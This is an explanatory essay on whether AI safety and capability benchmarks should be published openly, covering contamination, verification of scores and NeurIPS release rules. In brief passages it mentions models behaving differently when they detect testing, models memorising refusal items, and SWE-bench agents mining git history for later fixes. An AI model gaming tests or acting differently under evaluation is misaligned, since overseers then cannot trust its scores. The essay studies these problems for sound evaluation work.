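# Open publication of AI benchmarks and the durability of safety evaluation

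## What is a benchmark, and what does releasing one involve?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which researchers use to compare systems. Each task or question is called an item. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a quality review of 24 benchmarks, adds, following earlier work, that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark once a research community adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods. Academic groups usually make adoption easy by putting the whole test online, including the questions, answers and code. Whether this practice suits tests of an AI system's safety is disputed.

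People use the words "benchmark" and "evaluation" differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. The guide uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks, but notes that other people call the set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. The second usage is clearer because it gives the test and the act of testing separate names.

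### The making of a 600-item benchmark

Suppose a university group wants to know how chatbots handle questions about dangerous chemicals. It writes 600 items, each a message that a user might send. Of these, 300 are requests for dangerous information, such as how to make a nerve agent. The other 300 sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about which cleaning products never to mix. A good model refuses the dangerous requests and answers the harmless ones. For each item, the group records whether the model should refuse or answer, along with a short reference reply. These records make up the answer key.

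The even split is meant to set a floor of 50%, which is what a model scores if it either refuses everything or helps everyone. Other scores can then be compared with that floor. Reuel and colleagues want authors to report such floors, along with human performance, because scores are hard to interpret without them.

The group then validates the items. Two chemists who wrote none of them label all 600 without seeing the key, and the group rewrites or replaces any item where they disagree with the key. To mark free-text replies, the group uses a second language model as a judge, because a model can refuse in too many ways for simple text matching to catch. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate such a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. Here, people might mark 100 replies by hand and count how often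 the judge agrees.

A harness is the software that presents a benchmark's items to a model, collects the replies and scores them. Its design involves many small decisions, such as how to word the instructions and how much reasoning to allow the model before it replies, and changing any of them can change the score. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) treat a score as a joint property of at least five things: the system, the harness, the effort put into drawing out the system's best performance, the population of items sampled, and whether information about the answers had already reached the system.

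Suppose a model handles 540 of the 600 items correctly, or 90%. If the items are a fair sample of such requests, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 600), about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87.6% to 92.4%. Another model that scores 91% is therefore not clearly better. Readers often aren't given even this basic estimate of uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues found that for 14 of the 24 benchmarks they assessed, the developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty.

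The group then writes its paper, posts its files and opens a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. It may have to post the files by this point, because NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, requires the code and datasets for papers accepted to its 2026 evaluations track to be public by the final version. Other organizations then use the test. A company runs it before a launch and publishes the result, and a government institute adds the items to its own collection.

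Careful users tune prompts on one set of items and compute the final score on another. If they use the same items for both, the score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network's guide suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a few more for manual experiments. For the chemistry test, that leaves 120 to 180 items for the final score. With 120, the margin of error around a score of 90% grows to more than five points either way.

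Developers collect text from the web to train their next models. Training data is the material a model learns from. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines test data as a separate dataset for judging performance objectively. Once the 600 items are on a public page, keeping them out of the training data is largely the developer's job. The benchmark's creators can help by putting a canary string in the files, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove them, but as Reuel and colleagues point out, they cannot force anyone to use it.

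### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A safety evaluation measures whether a model is dangerous, in its abilities or its behaviour. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran one of each on the same small model, a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts per test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many academic subjects, the model answered 51.4% correctly. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages that includes some attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, it produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases.

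The line between the two kinds of test is not clean. A test of whether a model can design a nerve agent measures a capability, and people run it for reasons of safety. For behaviour the International Network's guide has a separate term, propensity evaluation, meaning a test of how likely a model is to respond in certain ways; it also sets apart safeguard testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The 600-item chemistry test is mostly a test of propensity. A model that has learnt which 300 messages to refuse would get a perfect score on it and might still answer the 301st. (A model may also act differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.)

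### How much to release

"Releasing a benchmark" can mean publishing anything from a one-paragraph description to a complete record of every exchange with every model. The table shows the options on a scale, using the chemistry test as an example.

| What the group publishes | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A description only | Whether the method makes sense and the reported numbers are consistent | The items, the key and every score |
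| A description and sample items | The style, difficulty and soundness of the samples | Whether the remaining items resemble them |
| All 600 items, without answers | Coverage, duplicates and ambiguous wording; how any available model replies | The key, and so the official scores |
| All items with answers | Errors in the key; the score of any model the outsider can run | Whether the group's own set-up produced the published figures |
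| Items, answers, code and model transcripts | Each step from prompt to final score, item by item | Whether the transcripts are genuine, and what the models saw in training |

A sample of items is weaker evidence of a benchmark's quality than it seems. If the group draws 20 items at random and all 20 are sound, about 80 of the other 580 could still be bad, because even with a flaw rate of 14%, all 20 would be sound about one time in twenty. Authors also seldom pick their samples at random.

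Publishing a test's questions but withholding the answers protects some tests better than others. An answer that took an expert a week to work out is hard to reconstruct. In the chemistry test, each answer is a choice between refusing and helping, so a developer who hired a competent chemist could probably rebuild most of the answer key in a few days.

Transcripts, the last addition on the scale, let outsiders check the scoring without access to the model. They can reread the replies, correct the judge's errors and recalculate the total. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to keep the logs of both the tested model and the judging model. It also tells them to record the model version, provider, exact code version and settings, because the logs may later be impossible to interpret without these details.

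A single scale is a simplification, because a group can release code and data separately. The chemistry group, for example, could publish its harness and withhold all 600 items. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) sorts studies by whether the authors share only a textual description, text with code, text with data, or all three. Who gets access also matters. In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) propose labels for a register of benchmarks, including "public", "public without labels", private but open to researchers, and closed for internal or industrial use. In practice, movement along the scale goes one way, because a group that has published 20 items can publish the rest next year but cannot then recall the copies.

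### Three ways to check a score

Someone who says a result "checks out" may mean that they reran the same test, ran a new test of the same kind, or confirmed a reported figure without seeing the test. The technical terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" do not help much, because disciplines use them in different and sometimes contradictory ways, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Usage also varies within machine learning. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), replicating a result means writing one's own code, potentially with different data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS programme, reserves "replicable" for work with different data and treats a new implementation on the same data as a test of robustness.

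**Rerunning** means using the same items, key, harness and model and checking whether the score is the same. Reproducibility, in the narrow sense adopted by the National Academies, means that an outside party can do this. In ordinary computation, one often expects results to match to the last digit. A language model's new score is more likely to be close to the old one than identical, because outputs vary even when the evaluator turns random sampling off, according to the International Network's guide. Rerunning is also harder than it should be. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined, 17 had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and 4 more had scripts for only part of them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices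 for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

A successful rerun rules out undisclosed settings and counting errors, but it does not reveal whether a model has memorised the answer key, since such a model will get the same high score every time.

**Repeating with new items** addresses a broader claim. The chemistry group, or a rival, writes another 600 messages by the same method and tests the same model on them. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. For most purposes, and surely for safety, people care about generalized accuracy, because no real user will send exactly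 those 600 messages. The original items need not be public, since a good description of how the group wrote them may be enough. But a second set is expensive, and if the scores differ, doubt remains because the new items may simply be harder.

When a test stays secret, outsiders need a way to **verify a reported score without seeing the items**. The simplest is to have a trusted third party run the test. NIST (2026) launched a program of this kind in July, called the AI Technology Evaluation. Data providers submit datasets that nobody else can obtain, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The program began with three tests and results from a single model. Outsiders must rely on NIST's competence and neutrality.

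Cryptography can replace part of that trust. In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor encrypts the items and the scoring code, the developer encrypts the model, and both load their files into a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model, code and items. Anyone who trusts the hardware's maker can check the signature. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, addressed the case where the items are public and the model is secret. They used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. For models with tens of billions of parameters, such proofs still require too much computation to be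 practical, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Neither method shows that the test was any good, because a score on 600 badly written items can still be signed and tamper-proof.

### Contamination and durability

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers other than through the ability the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues introduce the idea by comparing two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other because she had seen the answer key. Training on the published key is the obvious route, and they describe several others, including looking up the answers during the test. Prior knowledge is not in itself contamination. A model that learnt from a chemistry textbook that two cleaning products make a toxic gas has knowledge the test is meant to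 measure, which it would not get from memorising that the answer to item 212 is "help".

Suppose the items a model has memorised are no easier or harder than the others. If it would get a share *p* of the items right without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that would get 70% of the chemistry items right by itself and has memorised 200 of the 600 answers will score about 80%. A reader who sees 80% on a leaderboard cannot work back to 70% without knowing *c*, and for a closed model nobody outside the company can know it.

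Durability is how long a test's scores keep their original meaning. Contamination shortens it. Even without contamination, a benchmark can stop being useful through saturation, when models all score so close to the top that the test no longer distinguishes them. Saturation is visible on the leaderboard, but a contaminated safety test can go on producing plausible, reassuring scores long after they have stopped being meaningful.

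Releasing all 600 items lets as many people as possible find mistakes, rerun the scores and build on the work. It also makes the answers available to models that will later take the test. Withholding the items protects later scores, but most people then have to trust those scores without being able to check them.

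## Why do researchers expect benchmarks to be public?

Most machine learning researchers expect to be able to download a benchmark, answers included, because they have worked that way for decades. But in the field's first formal evaluations, starting in the 1980s, US government agencies gave every team the same training data while a referee withheld the test data. Researchers later stopped using a referee, largely for convenience. They now give good scientific arguments for openness, but several would hold about as well if only the methods and results were public.

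### Shared training data, hidden test data

The older method began as an answer to a funding problem. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that the field was prone to "glamor and deceit", with theories that impressed people more than its translations did. US work on machine translation nearly stopped for decades. By the mid-1980s funders had grown wary of AI as a whole. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, proposed to reassure them with stricter evaluation. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, Wayne enlisted NIST to build shared collections of recorded speech and judged his program by how well its systems recognized the words in them.

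The computational linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task framework. The organizers publish a training set of examples with their correct answers. Teams enrol and compete to use that set to build the program that best predicts the answers to new examples. Each team sends its program to a referee, who runs it on test data that no team has seen and reports the score. When DARPA applied the method to machine translation in the late 1980s, it paid NIST to prepare the hidden data and act as referee.

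Hiding the test suited the funders because no team could get a good score through persuasion. Kenneth Church, who later wrote a tribute to Wayne, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year came to test themselves every hour, presumably on their own data, since a referee could not have scored their systems that often.

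Some of DARPA's contests also fell short of today's norm of sharing code. They let teams keep their programs and working methods confidential, as the Stanford statistician David Donoho notes in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). Losing teams therefore might not learn how a rival had done better.

### How test sets became downloads

In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets on a public file server. It grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which researchers adopted quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. The next year Wayne's program issued a prototype of TIMIT, a speech dataset, on CD-ROM. TIMIT contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, already divided into a training part and a test part. Anyone who owned the disc had both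 parts, so researchers had to rely on self-discipline to stay away from the test part.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits introduced in 1998, completed the change. Three researchers assembled it from NIST's images and made all 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images freely available. One of them, Yann LeCun, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website.

Referees survived mainly in competitions. From 2006 to 2009 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict its subscribers' film ratings. It published about 100 million ratings for training and kept about 3 million secret. Netflix used half of the secret ratings for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Splitting them was sensible because a team that submits often enough can tune its program to the leaderboard's half without seeing it, and 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

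For ordinary papers, though, downloadable test sets became the norm. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt asks why this worked at all. Critics warn that researchers who reuse a test for years will overfit to it, building models suited to its quirks. Hardt grants this and most other criticisms in the article announcing the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that statistics "prescribed locking test sets in a vault", but practitioners put them on the internet.

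His explanation is that public tests ranked models well, even though they were a poor measure of each model's performance. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and its ranking of popular models largely agrees with the ranking on the far bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracies, however, did not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar.

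This is reassuring for someone choosing the better of two designs, but much less so for someone deciding whether a model refuses dangerous requests often enough to be released, because that decision depends on the score itself.

The evidence also does not transfer easily to language models. ImageNet-era models all learnt from the same training images, whereas language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a worse student may score higher by cramming better. He proposes training every model a little further on the same practice material before testing it, but companies do not always give the access this requires.

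Another difference is that most of MNIST is training data, while a typical benchmark for language models, like the 600-item chemistry test, has no training set, so sharing its data means sharing the test itself. The conventions for sharing data have carried over anyway. Since 2025, for instance, NeurIPS has required authors in its benchmark track to host their data in a lasting, accessible place, as Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*.

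### Donoho's case for removing friction

Donoho makes the most ambitious defence of openness. He argues that AI has progressed so quickly in recent years because of what he calls frictionless reproducibility, where a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes and start changing it. It combines shared data, shared code that others can run unchanged, and challenges, which are public contests on a defined task with a numerical score.

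Donoho thinks that fields move fastest when they have shared data, shared code and a challenge, and he supports this by considering what happens when one is missing. Without a challenge, researchers lack a common goal, so their efforts scatter. In a challenge without shared code, such as the Netflix contest, people see who won but cannot build on the winning method. Clinical research often has tasks and code but no shared data, because only a few approved researchers may see the patients' records, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Donoho also thinks that if deep learning had never taken off in 2012, some other technique would have improved in much the same way.

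The second claim is speculative, as Donoho partly admits. The first rests on decades of first-hand observation and on comparisons between fields that differ in many other respects. He estimates that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, an obvious rival explanation for AI's progress. Still, it is hard to believe that easy sharing made no difference.

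Nothing in Donoho's reasoning rules out the referee and hidden test of the common task framework, although his definition of a challenge mentions neither. The definition lists a shared public dataset, a scoring rule, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard. He praises CASP, a protein structure prediction contest that has run since 1994, for following all three practices rigorously. Entrants there receive a protein's sequence and must predict its three-dimensional shape before the organizers release the answer. The protein-folding program AlphaFold became known through CASP, and the 2024 Nobel Prize for that work was the first for benchmark-driven research, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

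So the case for frictionless research is mostly a case for open training data, code and results. Public test items also speed up research, because researchers can finish an experiment in minutes instead of waiting for a referee. Practice items of the same kind would restore most of that speed.

### Do the arguments need the items?

**Comparison on equal terms** is the oldest reason for sharing a benchmark, and it requires everyone to take the same test under the same conditions. A referee can arrange this without showing anyone the test items, as NIST did for DARPA. In the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), Sculley and colleagues call for giving such contests more weight in judging generative AI, partly because their organizers have long experience preventing leaks.

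Fair comparison depends more on details of method than on access to the test items. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered this with SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark in which AI agents fix bugs in real software projects. CAISI ran the test with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. Everyone had the same items, but the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use. CAISI noticed the difference only when its staff read transcripts that the other evaluators had posted.

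Publishing the items can make a comparison less fair if one developer has filtered them out of its training data and another has not. The best argument for public items in comparisons is that private ones require a referee to run every model, including old ones that the community wants as baselines, and somebody has to pay for that.

Public items are most useful for **finding errors**, although part of that work can be done without them. When many models have taken a test, one can calculate a discrimination score for each item *i*, *r*ᵢ = corr(*x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is a model's score on the item, *s*ᵢ is its total on all the other items, and the correlation is taken across models. A good item has a high value, because models that do well elsewhere tend to get it right. A value near or below zero may indicate a flaw in the item. For example, a wrong answer key can produce a negative value,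 because the better models give the correct answer and are marked wrong.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, applies such an analysis to 567 items from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, using results from 66 models. One item had a value of 0.84. Two others the researchers singled out had values near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. The team repeated the analysis with 72 newer models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with expert-reviewed items. Fewer items had low values, but some still did.

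The calculation needs only a grid of right and wrong marks, which the keeper of a secret test could publish without revealing any questions. But someone must read a suspicious item to learn whether it is actually wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's auditors read 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, even if every problem outside the sample is sound.

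Many readers with different expertise can check a public benchmark, and some have a reason to look closely because a bad item lowered their model's score. Someone who keeps a test secret can hire auditors, but cannot easily reproduce that scrutiny.

Outsiders can find loopholes in a benchmark when they have full logs, as users of SWE-bench did. Each SWE-bench task places an agent in a software project as it stood before somebody fixed a particular bug. Programmers usually record changes to a project's code with software called git. According to NIST, users discovered that agents were searching the git history and finding information about later versions of the code, which could reveal the fix.

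Once people knew about the loophole, they needed to know which past results it had affected. SWE-bench's public repository holds logs of the runs behind its leaderboard, including each agent's steps, so community members could check old submissions for it without rerunning anything. They could not have done this from the final scores or the benchmark items alone, because the evidence was in what the agents did.

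Such logs reveal nearly as much as the items themselves, because a record of a successful repair usually contains both the problem and the solution. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to protect a test publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which can bring similar benefits. If agents had used a trick on 5% of tasks, a random sample of 100 transcripts would miss it only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). But the sample would give only a rough idea of how much the trick had raised a particular model's score, and it could miss a rarer trick.

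**Scrutiny of what a test measures** is a separate matter, because a benchmark with a flawless answer key can still test the wrong thing. The April 2026 position paper gives an example from bAbI Task 15, an older set of puzzles meant to test basic deduction. In a typical item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 such items by the pattern of models' successes and failures. The items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, nearly all those with the answer "wolf" formed another, and "mouse" and "cat" made up most of the third. If the test measured deduction alone, the groups should have had little to do with which animal was the answer. Models' results apparently depended in part on which animals they tended to name.

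The grouping came from the scores, but nobody could have interpreted it without seeing the questions and answers. A few dozen items from each group would probably have been enough, though readers might need many more for a subtler test.

Public items can also make up for poor records. The creators of MNIST lost the exact procedure they had used to make it from NIST's images. In 2019, two researchers reconstructed the procedure by matching images from the two sets. They could not have done this if either set had been secret.

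The argument from **reuse by groups without money** depends more directly than the others on public access to the benchmark items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. Under that rule, a student who cannot run the benchmark can hardly take part. A free download requires no permission and no budget beyond computing time. A referee could offer free testing, but would then bear the cost and decide whose algorithms to test.

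Even when anyone can download a benchmark, however, few can afford to train a leading model, and Hardt is sympathetic to the complaint that benchmarks therefore give large technology companies a structural advantage. Easy reuse also keeps benchmarks in use after they stop being informative. By 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a popular benchmark for toxic output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but people still used it widely after 2024.

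For some research, the results are more useful than the items. For example, a researcher studying which questions are too easy can use other people's saved responses without paying to run any models.

**Protection against selective reporting** mainly requires a record of every attempt. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good harness settings, and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If it reports only the best score, that score will on average be nearly 1.9 points too high. Publishing the benchmark's items doesn't reveal the other 19 runs. A referee who limits the number of attempts and publishes every result addresses the problem more directly. Netflix also addressed it more directly by keeping back a second set of ratings for the final decision.

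Public items help outsiders check for selective reporting. If a company reports the three benchmarks on which its model did well and leaves out a fourth, anyone with access to the model can run the fourth. If that benchmark is secret, the check depends on its keeper choosing to run it. The advantage of public items is largely absent before a model's release, when the most important safety decisions are made, because outsiders usually have no access to the model then.

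### The proposal for item-level releases

In the April 2026 position paper, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and four other institutions draw on several of these arguments to propose a rule that everyone who publishes an evaluation should release item-level data in a standard format "whenever legally and ethically feasible". The data would consist of each item's content, the test conditions, each model's response, and the score for each response. Evaluators already produce all of this when they run a test, but most discard it after calculating the total score.

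Newer models score far higher on MMLU-Pro than one might expect, given that it was designed to be harder. The improvement could come from real ability, items that were always too easy, or contamination, and overall percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

To show that the rule can be followed in practice, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items from existing benchmarks. Each entry records the model's settings and stores the original item separately from the exact text the model received. With both versions, a reader can check whether a difference in scores came from the model or from the harness's instructions.

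The researchers argue that openness can help prevent contamination, although a public archive of test items could also cause it. They say developers currently often do not know which benchmark items exist or where copies have ended up, so they cannot reliably remove them from training data. A standard archive would give developers a list to filter against. Outsiders could also use models' responses to look for signs of memorisation and to check a developer's claim to have cleaned its data.

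This argument is convincing for tests that are already online, which is where OpenEval's items came from, because a good index of them can only make filtering easier. It is weaker for a test that nobody has yet published, because keeping it offline protects it without any effort by developers. Filtering also depends on developers' goodwill and skill. A careless company could train on the released file instead of using it to remove the items, and a filter that looks for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. The researchers do not measure whether releases reduce contamination on balance. They accept that signs of memorisation in the responses are not conclusive and need further investigation.

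They also accept substantial exceptions to protect the integrity of tests. Benchmark authors may withhold some items and use them for periodic independent re-evaluation. They may restrict sensitive material to researchers who register, agree to conditions and, where necessary, prove who they are. Or they may delay release for a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle, if they announce the schedule in advance. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well these safeguards work or whether anyone will keep paying for them.

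These allowances make the proposal less radical than its title suggests. The chemistry group could withhold part of its test, release the rest along with every model's responses, and still comply. It would have to explain what it withheld, whereas groups that discard their item-level results now seldom have to give an explanation.

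## Which rules and rewards push authors to release their tests?

NeurIPS gives authors less room to withhold items than the April 2026 proposal does. Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, the chemistry group may hide some items, but its paper must rely mainly on the items it publishes. If the group publishes none, NeurIPS will not credit it with a new dataset. Few authors need much pressure to publish their tests, because other researchers can use and cite a public test more easily than a secret one.

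### A separate track for datasets

Before 2021, NeurIPS accepted fewer than five papers about new datasets a year, plus about ten that compared algorithms across a wide range of datasets, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021). Vanschoren and Yeung partly blamed the reviewing guidelines, which suited papers about algorithms better than papers about data. A top score on a popular dataset also helped a paper get accepted, so researchers had a reason to keep using such datasets and little reason to build better ones.

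Vanschoren and Yeung hoped that a separate track, with its own criteria, would change this. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reported 484 submissions in the first year. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reported 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, when growth fell below 10%. The organizers have also described submissions as doubling every year through 2024, but the first doubling took two years.

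In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of submissions, or roughly 460 papers, which made it about as selective as the main track, at 25.8%. Some of this growth would surely have happened anyway, because language models created demand for tests, and some of the papers would otherwise have gone to other conferences. Still, someone who builds a benchmark can now get a full NeurIPS publication for it. The first year's papers appeared in separate proceedings, but the organizers now publish the track's papers alongside those of the main conference.

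The organizers of this NeurIPS track have a lot of influence over how authors release tests. In a review of 2025, NeurIPS reported that 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation.

### How the release rules tightened

NeurIPS (2021) made accessibility a key criterion from the start, requiring that people be able to find and obtain a dataset without personally asking the lead researcher. In select cases, the early rules let authors with a solid reason delay release for up to a year after the submission deadline, as long as reviewers had access in the meantime. The organizers also welcomed papers on good data collection methods when authors could not share the data itself.

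By 2025 the organizers had become stricter about private data. Authors could still write about data practices without sharing everything, but NeurIPS (2025) warned that private datasets "cannot be listed as contributions" and told authors to validate their methods on public data. Under tighter hosting rules, authors had to put new datasets on one of four established platforms (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML or Dataverse) or provide a suitable site of their own. They also had to attach a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard format that software can read. If the file was invalid or the data inaccessible, the organizers could desk-reject the paper, meaning reject it without sending it to reviewers, according to NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* (2025).

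| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for making data public | Final version, or up to a year after submission in select cases | Final version | Final version |
| Hosting | Authors' choice, with a plan for maintenance | Four preferred platforms, or a suitable alternative | Same as 2025 |
| Code | Open source if the dataset needs it | Required for datasets and benchmarks | Required for reusable tools and benchmark suites; other authors may justify leaving it out |
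| Private data | Papers on collection methods welcome even without the data | Not a contribution, though a hidden set may accompany a public one | A hidden set may accompany a public one |

The 2025 changes were mainly meant to make reviewing more consistent. Aroyo and colleagues explained that reviewers had no standard way to assess datasets, so their judgments were inconsistent and they could overlook good datasets. Once the data was on a standard platform and described in a standard format, software could check the basics. The organizers had encouraged authors to supply Croissant files in 2024, but many found them a burden. By 2025 the four platforms could generate the files automatically. The organizers also wanted people to be able to find and load the datasets long after the conference.

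Authors largely complied. Over 80% of papers accepted in 2025 used a few widely adopted platforms, chiefly those four, and another 13% used the authors' own or custom-built sites. In a survey of 851 authors and 155 reviewers, 63% of the authors rated the hosting and metadata requirements as effective or very effective in improving quality standards. These opinions are weak evidence that quality improved, because respondents chose whether to answer and the organizers had no comparison group. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded.

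Of those reviewers, 77% said the datasets were easy to access, but 11% had judged the papers without inspecting the datasets directly. Requiring access evidently doesn't ensure that every reviewer looks at the data.

Reviewers need access to the data to check its quality before publication, but the public does not. Lasting public access serves later users, and a fixed collection of photographs is still useful to them after everyone has seen it, while a test may not be. The organizers did not address this difference when they explained the 2025 rules, although their call invited work on reducing contamination in language models.

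### What changed in 2026

For 2026 the organizers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. They reasoned that choosing what to measure and how to interpret the results often shapes scientific conclusions as much as model design does. NeurIPS (2026) therefore invited papers that study evaluation itself, including critiques of existing benchmarks, negative results and attempts to reproduce earlier findings. Authors need not introduce a new model, beat an earlier score or contribute a new dataset. If they do contribute a dataset, they must explain which claims it can support.

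The rules on release hardly loosened. Authors had to submit their data and any required code in final form with the paper by 6 May 2026, and reviewers had to be able to open them without asking the lead researcher for access. Papers that didn't meet these requirements could be desk-rejected. Once a paper is accepted, its authors must make their data and code public by the deadline for the final, or camera-ready, version. NeurIPS warns in its hosting guidelines that those who don't may lose their place in both the conference and the proceedings.

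The code rule is less clear. NeurIPS requires code at submission when a paper's main contribution is a reusable artefact that reviewers have to inspect, and it gives benchmark suites as an example. Its reviewing guidelines, however, list code for papers on benchmark design as "strongly encouraged" and tell reviewers to consider the authors' justification for omitting it. Given this ambiguity, a cautious author will supply the code.

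One of the two exceptions for data is in the NeurIPS (2026) FAQ, which lets authors keep a private hold-out set, for example to avoid contamination. They must describe this set in the paper, but the main contribution "should be the publicly released portion". The 2025 FAQ had the same rule, so it predates the renaming.

Authors may also restrict a dataset to people with approved credentials when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. This is called gated access. Approval must be quick and open to a large section of the public, and authors must guarantee that the procedure will last for many years. The organizers stress that gated access is exceptional and that authors who use it for other reasons risk desk rejection.

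### The chemistry test at NeurIPS

If the chemistry group had submitted its 600-item test in 2026 and been willing to publish everything, it would have had little trouble with the rules. It would have uploaded the items, key and harness, removed its members' names from the files so that reviewers could not tell who wrote them, and completed the Croissant file, including fields on the data's limitations, biases and social effects.

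The choice of platform affected how soon authors had to make their test items public. Kaggle and Dataverse let authors share a private preview link with reviewers, whereas Hugging Face users had to make the dataset public when they submitted. A group that used a preview link could keep its items off the open web at least until decisions were due on 24 September, about 20 weeks after submission. The delay might keep the items out of the training data for a company's next model if the company was about to collect that data, but the protection would soon end.

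The group might also worry about publishing 300 requests for dangerous information. Its best option would be gated access, which has some support in the reviewing guidelines. NeurIPS says a paper may need an ethics review if, for example, it presents a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails without appropriate gated access. The organizers therefore accept that the content of a safety test can justify restrictions. The chemistry group would have a weaker case, because its dangerous items are questions and the right answer to each is a refusal, so reading all 300 would not teach someone how to make a nerve agent.

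Gated access would be harder to justify as protection against contamination. The organizers' examples all concern sensitive content, though one could argue that keeping a safety test out of training data also serves the public good. Gated access would also only partly protect the scores. It would stop web crawlers, which collect text automatically, but an AI company's employee could still apply for access.

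The rules would clearly allow the group to publish 400 items and hide 200. The 400 would have to meet all the hosting requirements, and the group would describe the hidden 200 in its paper. The organizers set no minimum public share, so publishing 200 items and hiding 400 might also be acceptable if reviewers found the 200 public items a sufficient contribution by themselves.

This is a real concession, but it gives the group little reason to do the extra work. The chemists have to write and check all 600 items, yet the paper must rest mainly on 400. The hidden items may help persuade reviewers that the group has dealt with overfitting, which the guidelines tell reviewers to consider. But a reviewer who thinks a 400-item dataset is too small can't count the other 200 as part of the main contribution. And if the most interesting finding was that models did much worse on the hidden items, a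 reviewer could fairly object that the paper's contribution lay in the part nobody could see.

If the group hides all 600 items, it cannot publish the test as a new dataset. It could show the items to reviewers through a private link, but it would have to make them public by the camera-ready deadline, however good the reviews were.

### Does the opening to analytical papers help?

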